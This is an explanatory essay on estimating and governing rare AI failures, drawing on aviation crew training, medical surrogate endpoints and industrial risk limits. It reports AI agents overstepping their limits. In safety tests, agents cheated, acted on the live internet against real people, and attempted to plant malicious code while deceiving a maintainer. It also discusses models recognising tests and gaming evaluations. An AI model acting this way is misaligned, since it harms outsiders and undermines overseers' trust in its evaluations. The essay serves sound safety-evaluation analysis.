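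Jones and colleagues found that at least one failure across many requests can be very likely even when no single request is especially risky. They therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure, using the measured probabilities for ordinary requests and the fitted line for the riskiest. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Sampling hundreds of answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to reduce it. Angell and colleagues later combined the two. They estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, and used 30% of them to predict the riskiest among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, and the random split put versions of most of these requests on both sides.

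### Graders, access and inputs

All these methods need a definition of the failure before testing, so they can't reveal failures that nobody has thought of. They also need a grader that recognises the failure. In the file-loading task, every piece of code that Reichherzer and colleagues counted as a failure in the later stages of the fine-tune loaded the file safely. It failed the benchmark's security test because it didn't handle an error message properly. The counted rate was correct for that test but gave very little information about how often the model writes code that an attacker could exploit.

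On average, importance sampling adds the real model's false-alarm rate to the estimate, just as ordinary sampling does. In the example with lists and paragraphs, the real model refuses about twice as often as the unsafe version, so a refusal has a weight of 2. If the grader mistakes one refusal in 1,000 answers for a dangerous answer, that adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true failure rate. But importance sampling leaves far fewer answers to check, and the company can have a person review the flagged answers with the highest weights, since those affect the result most.

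Most of the methods also require more access than sending requests and reading answers. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and those of Liu and colleagues and of Parulekar and Liu require its internal activations. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full token probabilities of both versions of the model. A developer has all of these for its own models, but an outside tester usually doesn't unless the developer agrees to share them or a regulator demands them, as the European Commission now can. Jones and colleagues' method can work with answers alone if the tester can ask each question hundreds of times.

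Longer answers make importance sampling harder. An answer's weight is the product of one factor for each token, so small differences compound. If the unsafe version makes every token in a failing answer just 1% more likely, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about one in 21,000. Weights can vary so much that a few answers determine the whole estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. The agent with access to hospital records may produce many thousands of tokens in a session.

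An estimate for one wording of a request may also be almost useless for predicting the failure rate of another. The estimate of five in a trillion was for a request asking Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimated failure rate for the riskiest version was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times as high.

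A company can reduce this problem by estimating the failure rate for each of many requests from its own traffic. Sampling 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 requests would take a million samples and cost about $1,000 at a tenth of a cent per sample. The company could then use extreme-value forecasting to allow for riskier wordings that were not among those requests. The forecast holds only if future requests come from the same distribution, and malicious users change their requests when they find a wording that works.

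## Measuring behaviour, incidents and near misses instead of disasters

When a severe failure is too dangerous to provoke in a test, or too complicated to estimate from a model's probabilities, an evaluator can use a substitute measure, which tracks something more frequent that she thinks predicts the failure. For example, a hospital worried that its software agent might wipe all its records can count how often the agent tries to delete a file without permission. Aviation has decades of experience with substitute measures.

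### Cockpit crew training

After a NASA workshop in 1979, many airlines and air forces began teaching cockpit crews to communicate clearly, share out tasks and speak up about mistakes. This training, known as crew resource management, is meant to prevent accidents that crews cause through poor coordination or leadership. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues argued in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (1990), a paper first presented in 1989, that nobody could judge the training by accident rates, because accidents are so rare that a single one greatly changes an airline's rate. A fall in accidents at one organisation, which some enthusiasts had credited to the training, could easily have been chance.

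Helmreich and colleagues proposed other measures, including pilots' attitudes, crews' behaviour in simulators and on ordinary flights, and incidents serious enough to require a formal report. They had the most data on attitudes, from a 25-item questionnaire about topics such as a captain's responsibilities and the effects of stress. In an earlier study, researchers had used the answers to correctly classify more than 90% of the crew members whom trained observers rated as effective or ineffective.

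Attitudes improved on average after the course, but some participants' attitudes worsened. The table gives the share of participants whose attitudes worsened on each of the questionnaire's three scales.

| Scale | Airline (1,371 people) | US Air Force transport command (882 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Recognising the effects of stress | 14.9% | 16.8% |

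Some of these shifts may be noise, since people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. But Helmreich and colleagues also suspected that those who rejected the training might be the worst at coordinating. If so, an average improvement could be misleading. Suppose 10% of pilots cause half of all crew-related accidents. If the training cuts the risk by 40% among the other 90% and raises it by 40% among that 10%, the average attitude improves but the number of accidents stays the same.

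Behaviour was also difficult to measure. In one organisation that trained its observers less systematically, more than 60% of ratings were the middle score, and one observer gave that score to all 32 of his crews. In an organisation where many simulator instructors seemed to disagree with the course, trained crews received lower ratings than untrained ones. The course may have backfired, or the instructors may have marked crews down for doing what it taught.

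Later reviews also left it unclear whether crew resource management training improved safety. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) covered 58 published accounts and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better. A follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Reactions were still good, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed.

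*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O’Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) analysed 51,570 survey responses from US naval aviators. About 83% agreed that their unit's programme was improving performance and safety, which is less impressive than it sounds because 85% of answers across the whole survey were equally favourable. Aviators scored an average of 73% on a short knowledge test. In a separate attitude questionnaire (553 aviators according to the paper's abstract, 526 according to its methods section), they valued communication and assertiveness, and tended to think that stress affected other people's performance more than their own.

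The researchers then examined 238 serious jet and helicopter mishaps from 1997 to 2007. They left out large transport and surveillance aircraft, whose mishaps were too rare to be useful. Neither the overall mishap rate nor the rate of mishaps involving a failure of crew coordination changed significantly over the period.

This is only weak evidence against the training. The Navy had introduced it in the late 1980s and gave it to every aviator throughout the period. We would expect a steady mishap rate whether the training prevented no mishaps or half of them every year. Even if the programme had improved midway, 238 mishaps are too few to detect a modest gain. With equal flying hours in each half of the period, the rate would have had to fall by about 30% for a comparison to have 80% power. Withholding the training from some squadrons would have allowed a proper comparison, but O’Connor and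 colleagues considered that unethical given the favourable evidence on attitudes and behaviour.

### When a substitute measure is valid

Medical researchers often face the same choice, because counting deaths takes longer than measuring blood pressure or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The treatment's effect on the measurement must reliably predict its effect on deaths, and it may not do so even if patients with worse measurements die more often. The prediction is most likely to be reliable when the treatment can change the risk of death only by changing the measurement.

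The statistician Ross Prentice turned this into a formal test. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, gives his main condition for outcomes that occur over time. In a simplified form, it is:

P(outcome | substitute, treatment) = P(outcome | substitute)

Once we know a patient's reading, learning whether she received the treatment should not change our estimate of her chance of dying. If treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same reading, the treatment is affecting their risk of death in a way the reading doesn't reflect.

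The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed the classic failure of a substitute measure. Ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat, is associated with a nearly fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Doctors reasoned that suppressing these arrhythmias after a heart attack would save lives. US regulators had approved three drugs to suppress them in patients with severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs.

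CAST randomly assigned heart-attack survivors to one of these drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The drugs did control the heartbeats, because the trial enrolled only patients in whom they worked. Non-fatal events such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so counting near misses would not have revealed the danger either.

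Fleming and DeMets describe several reasons why a substitute may fail. It may be a symptom of the disease but play no part in causing the outcome, or the outcome may have other causes that the treatment doesn't affect. The treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that the substitute doesn't measure. They consider unintended effects of the treatment the most important reason. In 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from heart disease by 9%, but other deaths rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin found 30% fewer deaths overall. Lower cholesterol therefore went with fewer total deaths for simvastatin but not, on average, for the earlier treatments. The same is likely to be true of AI, where a measure that predicted well for last year's filter may not do so for a filter that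 works differently.

For the hospital's software agent, we can write the relationship as:

disasters = near misses × share that become disasters + disasters without a near miss

Suppose that, across a large health service, agents make 1,000 unauthorised attempts to delete files a year, and one in 1,000 of these attempts destroys a hospital's records. Each year another hospital loses its records because an agent corrupts them during an authorised update, so there are two disasters a year in total. An intervention that stops half of the unauthorised attempts at random prevents a quarter of the disasters, while one that stops only attempts that the backups would have undone anyway prevents none.

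An intervention can also change how dangerous the remaining attempts are. Suppose the agents must now ask a member of staff before deleting anything. Unauthorised attempts fall by half, but staff get used to the warnings and stop checking the backups, so each remaining attempt is twice as likely to destroy the records. The health service would report a 50% improvement and still have two disasters a year.

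Near misses can still be worth measuring because they are much easier to count than disasters. At 1,000 attempts a year, the service would know within weeks whether it had halved them, but would need decades to find out whether disasters had fallen by a quarter. However, it can't infer a change in disasters from a change in near misses without checking the other terms in the equation.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* that between 20% and 78% of medical trials, depending on the disease and the definition, use a substitute for the real outcome as their main measure. In their guidelines, they ask researchers to be open about this and encourage them to record the real outcome as well, so that others can check the substitute later. An AI developer could easily do something similar by stating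 which severe failure each of its measures stands for, and what evidence there is that reducing the measure reduces the failure.

### The effort it takes to find a failure

For misuse, a natural substitute for counting disasters is to measure how long people take, or how many attempts they need, to get past a safeguard. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used this kind of measure in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a filter to catch story text in which somebody gets hurt, paid people to find examples that got past it, and retrained the filter on those examples. People then took longer to find new ones.

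This measure is useful because it produces numbers even when failures are extremely rare in ordinary use. Suppose testers need an average of ten hours to find a failure with the old filter and 20 hours with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, they need about 33 findings with each filter, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. (This assumes that findings are independent and come at a steady pace.)

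The measure is valid to the extent that criminals give up when a safeguard takes too much effort to break. This is plausible for someone acting on impulse, but less so for a well-funded group, which another ten hours would hardly deter. The average also leaves out what happens after a discovery. If one person takes 20 hours to find a working trick and posts it online, the next thousand people need only a few minutes each. The measure means very little for accidents, such as a hospital's agent wiping the records, because nobody is searching for a way to cause them.

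### Unsanctioned actions by agents under test

For accidents involving agents, evaluators can count how often an agent oversteps its task in a realistic test, including by breaking minor rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five advanced models in simulated hacking exercises, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Behaviour this frequent is easy to compare between models, but it may have little to do with whether an agent would harm someone outside the exercise.

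In July 2026, AISI unintentionally collected evidence on that more serious question. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

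Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says the cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so the ten runs with oversteps may amount to something closer to two independent events.

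AISI's tests also made such actions more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the challenge to solve it. OpenAI also points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake can't explain every case.

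### What these incidents reveal about worse events

AISI's incident was one of several in the summer of 2026, along with the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out on outside organisations during earlier tests. It is natural to see these incidents as warnings of something worse, and they do refute any claim that current agents never attack or deceive outsiders unless told to. One clear case is enough to refute that claim, even with few runs or unusual conditions.

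Estimating the probability of disaster from the incidents is much harder. AISI found no resulting harm, but by the calculation used for any series of tests without failures, 10 runs without harm are compatible with a 26% chance of harm in each. If the runs were in fact one or two connected events, the chance could be even higher. The outcome depended heavily on the maintainer, and AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases. Even if half of all maintainers would have accepted the code, the chance of a refusal would have been 50%.

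We also can't infer from these incidents how often agents overstep in ordinary use, where developers keep their filters on and most tasks don't involve hacking. AISI says it can't yet estimate this. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent believed that everything was part of the exercise, the incident is mostly evidence of poor judgement about what is real. It would be much more worrying if the agent knew the people were real, because better labelling of tests and real systems would not prevent a repeat.

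An evaluator can learn more from a near miss by asking what stopped it. In this case, an alert person did, and no technical barrier would reliably have done the same. Suppose that maintainers catch 99 of 100 such attempts today, but that more capable agents write code so convincing that maintainers catch only 90. If the number of attempts stayed the same, successful attacks would rise tenfold, but a developer that counted only attempts would see no change.

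### Reporting and definitions

Incident counts depend on how hard people look for incidents. Helmreich and colleagues warned that crew training might increase reported incidents simply by making pilots more aware of coordination problems. Suppose a course cuts true incidents from 1,000 a year to 500 and raises the share that pilots report from 20% to 40%. The airline would receive 200 reports a year both before and after the course, and would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

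AI incidents are subject to the same bias. AISI discovered its own when it searched all 122 runs after a general security monitor flagged unusual data transfers. Without that alert, it might have recorded no incidents. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour, which may add cases to earlier months. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day. The rise in disclosures that summer is therefore only weak evidence of a rise in incidents. To compare periods fairly, a developer should run the same search over a random sample of records from each period, whether or not anyone reported a problem.

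The definition of an incident can matter just as much. AISI's results could be reported as 19 actions, 10 runs or one main line of activity, so a tester could create a large apparent improvement by switching units. What a definition covers can also change while its wording stays the same. From 1997 to 2007, the Navy's most serious class of mishap included any with damage of more than $1 million. With 3% annual inflation, a repair that cost $800,000 in 1997 would cost about $1.08 million ten years later, so the same accident would move into that class.

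Causes are even harder to classify consistently. Crew coordination failures contributed to 69% of the mishaps that O'Connor and colleagues examined, compared with 56% in a study of the early 1990s. Coordination may have got worse, or investigators who had taken the course themselves may have been quicker to notice coordination failures.

### Training a model against the measure

A substitute measure can predict failures well at first, then stop predicting them because developers train the model to score well on it. Suppose a model fails 100 times in a million uses, and a test can detect 80 of those failures. Training removes 76 of the 80 and none of the others, so detected failures fall by 95% but total failures fall by only 76%. Another round of training removes the last four detectable failures. The test now detects no failures, but the model still fails 20 times in a million uses, and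 the developer can no longer use the test to tell whether the next version is better or worse.

The problem gets worse if training teaches the model to recognise the test, because the score can then improve without any reduction in failures. Airlines had a mild version of this problem. In one set of simulator sessions, about 20% of crew members said they knew something about the emergency beforehand, and a third of those said this made the session less useful.

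Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that such problems may already affect AI evaluations. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI used what it had learned to build a test of whether an agent exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* and the model's system card.

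In September 2026, AISI tested for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other organisations rely on. All the targets were simulated. Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's safety training fixed the behaviours the company already knew about but left the underlying problem in place. According to the post, Astra improved enormously on tests resembling known incidents but much less in realistic work settings, where less serious flags were about as common as before. The post says this pattern is difficult to explain any other way.

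The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Astra is more capable than Sol, so it may get further with an attack. Suppose both models try an attack in 20 of 100 runs, but Sol fails at the first step in 15 of them and Astra in only five. A tester who counts only attacks that get past the first step would record five for Sol and 15 for Astra. Astra would then be more dangerous than Sol but no more inclined to attack. Serious flags on ordinary coding tasks also halved, which suggests some real improvement unless Astra recognised the simulation. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its results. Publishing how often each model tried an attack, and how far it got, would help to separate these explanations.

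Evaluators can directly measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether and how readily the models could tell a test from real use. A model's good behaviour in a test is better evidence of how it will act after release if it can't tell the difference.

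The most practical protection is to keep some tests away from the people who train the model, as Chen and colleagues did with the benchmark their automated researchers never saw. If a model improves by 95% on the tests its developer used and by 30% on tests the developer didn't use, the smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the real improvement. But a private test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer that tries ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on an outside body's test is also training against that test, though more slowly.

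## Setting the acceptable failure rate and the standard of proof

The company with the output filter has so far accepted one failure in a million requests without giving a reason for that number. Even with perfect measurements, it would have to decide how many failures are too many. Separately, it must decide how strong the evidence has to be before it relies on the filter. Regulators of aircraft, factories and nuclear plants have made both choices for decades.

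### Limits on the risk of death

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours in US civil aviation. The paper also found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. An AI company that did the same would need to be careful about units, because at 100 million requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe in a billion requests would allow one every ten days.

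The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks in Britain, starts from the risk to each person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public. Below one in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE describes the numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate far below the limit for workers.

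Limits on individual risk are less useful for a product that almost everyone uses. If a chat model exposed a billion people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, each person's risk would be within HSE's lowest band, but about 1,000 people would die each year. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total, and it has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

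### Gross disproportion

Between the upper and lower limits, a British employer must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court expected the owner to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE interprets the ruling as calling for a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk.

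No formula sets how large the bias should be, but HSE gives rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. For risks to workers, a safeguard may cost up to three times its benefit before the cost is grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

Suppose a filter costs $15 million a year and prevents an expected $2.5 million of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it, because it costs six times what it saves. With a factor of 2 the company may also do without it, but with a factor of 10 it must install it. (A factor of 10 divides the break-even failure rate by ten.)

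HSE does not consider whether a particular firm can afford a safeguard. Under its rule, a start-up and a large developer with equally dangerous models would need the same filter. Mougan and colleagues, by contrast, would let a regulator consider a company's resources when demanding an evaluation.

The calculation requires an estimate of the harm that the safeguard prevents, which a company lacks when failures are rare. HSE mostly avoids this problem by starting from established good practice, and a firm can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Firms need an explicit calculation mainly where no good practice exists. AI companies have had little time to establish good practice, so they have to rely more on the calculation, even though its inputs are unreliable when failures are rare.

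### How much rarer should a larger disaster be?

Regulators often set limits for large accidents on an F–N curve, which shows, for each number of deaths, *N*, the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many people. For a single industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

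To extend this point to other numbers of deaths, a regulator needs a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an online textbook, gives the general formula:

*F* ≤ *C* ÷ *N*<sup>α</sup>

The constant *C* sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the line is neutral about accident size. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, which reflects extra aversion to large accidents. The table extends HSE's point both ways.

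| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, neutral (*C* = 0.01) | Highest yearly frequency, averse (*C* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

Extra aversion to large disasters makes the limit for 5,000 deaths 100 times stricter than the neutral limit. It also makes the limit for five deaths ten times looser, because the two lines cross at 50 deaths. The chat model handles 36.5 billion requests a year, so even the neutral limit for 5,000 deaths allows only one disaster in 18 quadrillion requests, a rate far too low for any test to demonstrate.

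Regulators disagree about whether to include the extra aversion. HSE says society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Yet its now-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, used the neutral line and noted that research had questioned explicit aversion. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, the Dutch government applies extra aversion to industrial hazards but counts every death equally when it decides how much to spend on flood defences. A large disaster may do harm that the number of deaths leaves out, such as overwhelming hospitals. That is a good reason for a steeper line, unless the company has already included this harm in its estimate of severity.

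Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that FN-lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, if the only possible accident at a chemical plant kills 50 people and happens on average once in 4,000 years, the plant breaks the neutral limit. A second plant stays just within the limit if its possible accidents kill exactly 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly chances of 0.9%, 0.09%, 0.009% and 0.001% respectively. But the second plant would average 3.7 deaths a century, and the first only 1.25. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm, giving large accidents more weight if society wants that.

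The limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. An AI company that wanted a lenient limit could therefore find an official precedent for it. HSE warns that its limit for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial sites.

### Who has to prove what

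A limit on the failure rate leaves open what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million requests. One rule lets a company use a filter unless tests show, at the 5% significance level, that its failure rate is above the limit. The opposite rule requires the company to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. The table compares a bad filter, which fails once in 100,000 requests, with a good one, which fails once in 10 million.

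| Tests | Bad filter passes if someone must show danger | Good filter passes if someone must show danger | Bad filter passes if the company must show safety | Good filter passes if the company must show safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 74% | over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 1% | over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 million | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 74% |
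| 4.75 million | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 92% |

If a filter can be kept off the market only by showing that it is dangerous, a company with a bad filter does best by testing as little as possible. Requiring the company to show that its filter is safe gives it a reason to run more tests, because too few will keep even a good filter off the market. The confidence level affects the number of tests needed much less than the acceptable failure rate does. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests without a failure, while making the acceptable failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many.

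If a failure is too rare for any feasible test, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests that the developers of the most dangerous models should bear the burden until evaluation methods improve. They would have to test for longer, meet higher standards of evidence and leave a wider margin below each danger threshold. This fits a severe and irreversible harm, but a strict version would block every new model, including the safe ones. HSE similarly criticises absolute limits on risk because, in practice, they can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases.

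The burden of proof also matters when a company compares two versions of a model. By convention, researchers assume that the versions fail equally often unless a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and the company tests each version 50,000 times. It should expect five failures from the old version and ten from the new one. An exact test at the 5% level will miss the doubling about 82% of the time.

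The convention makes sense if a false alarm is the worse mistake, as it may be for a scientist who doesn't want to announce a false discovery. For a severe failure, a miss is usually worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the update has doubled the failure rate. Releasing an update that doubled the rate would cause $20 million of extra harm, while delaying a harmless one would cost $1 million. With the 5% test, the expected cost of mistakes is about $1.7 million. If the company instead delays the update whenever the new version fails more often than the old one, it misses only 12% of doublings and delays 44% of harmless updates, and the expected cost of mistakes falls to about $0.6 million.

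Reversing the default means assuming that the update has doubled the failure rate until the tests rule this out. If the update has not changed the failure rate, the company needs about 258,000 tests of each version for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Detecting a real doubling with the same power takes about 236,000, so a study with that power is roughly the same size under either default. With only 50,000 tests of each version, however, the company would release most updates under the usual default and hold most of them back under the reversed one. Ruling out smaller increases takes many more tests, about 3.7 million of each version for a rise of 20%.

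### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds rather than an acceptable failure rate or probability of disaster. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that a model must not have unless the developer adds further safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm, for example by capping how much a model may add to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

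Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, suppose a company sets a risk threshold under which its model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a given type of attack. It estimates that 100 people a year will seriously seek the model's help and that its safeguards will stop 99 of them. The model may then raise the remaining person's chance of success by up to one in 10,000. The company sets the capability threshold at the test score that corresponds to that much help. If 1,000 people seek help instead and the safeguards stop the same share, ten people will get through, and the added risk could be ten times the limit.

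Their main reason for this arrangement is that a company can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of an attack. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies lack governments' intelligence about who might attack. But a capability is only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on the number of attackers and on society's defences. It is an even rougher guide to the risk of accidents, as with the hospital's software agent.

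Risk thresholds also let a company measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, which helps it divide its safety budget sensibly. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, though it can still cheat by producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the path to harm into steps and asking different assessors about each, so that no single assessor can easily sway the overall estimate.

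A company must also choose what to compare its model with. If it counts only the risk that the model adds to those already on the market, the total risk can grow with every release. For example, if each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, ten releases in a row can multiply it by about 2.6.

### What developers have committed to

Most developers have still not defined an acceptable level of risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe"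 or "acceptable" with no method for measuring them.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve without inventing anything. It would score 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with a median of 20%, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve oversight mostly by adopting what others already do, but nobody in the industry has written down a good method for setting a risk limit and testing against it.

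These scores rate written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They took their standard from a framework proposed by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the assessment. Another assessor might give different scores, but it is easy to check whether a policy states a maximum probability of harm.

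The law may discourage companies from stating a numerical limit on risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, and a promise to keep a risk below one in 10,000 a year is probably easier to violate than a promise to avoid "severe" risk. Regulators could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every developer to state a numerical limit.

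### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI's handling of its unreleased model Astra shows how a developer may act when its evidence is weak. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

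OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was under the threshold, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was over it. The burden was therefore on proving that the model was safe, not that it was dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI then classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it began to release the model, but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to more safeguards and restricted access, but did not prevent a release.

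The other decision concerned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to act in.

This was evidence of actual misbehaviour, while the August statement was about what Astra might be able to do. To apply a risk threshold, OpenAI would have needed an estimate of how often the model would cause serious harm in use, and a substitute measure like this can't provide one. OpenAI could make both decisions without that estimate because it treated missing or unfavourable evidence as a reason for caution.

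### Are numerical limits worth having?

Critics of numerical limits say that the numbers are arbitrary and that nobody can measure the risks. Kasirzadeh asks why a catastrophe should mean 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, and warns that a company could argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds but accept that companies may exploit uncertain estimates to get the result they want, and that expressing the result as a number can make it look more credible than it is.

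They reply that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, but without saying so. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can see a company relax its standards only if it has stated them. This is a good reason to publish a limit, but it doesn't make the estimates any better.

A limit's usefulness depends on how uncertain the risk estimate is. Suppose a company limits the yearly chance of a certain disaster to one in 10,000. If its experts' estimates range from one in 100 to one in 1,000, even the most optimistic expert puts the risk above the limit, and the company should not go ahead. If they range from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, the limit alone can't determine whether to go ahead. The company must also say whether it will act on the middle of the range or the cautious end, so that outsiders can challenge that choice. For now, Koessler and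 colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

A similar dispute arose during the drafting of the EU's AI Act over "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect who gets a job or an education. The Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible", and wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, supported the Parliament, arguing that the Commission's wording was unworkable because a company can always add one more safeguard.

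Their best evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without considering cost. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers still weighed safety against money, but the strict rule gave them a reason to hide how they did it.

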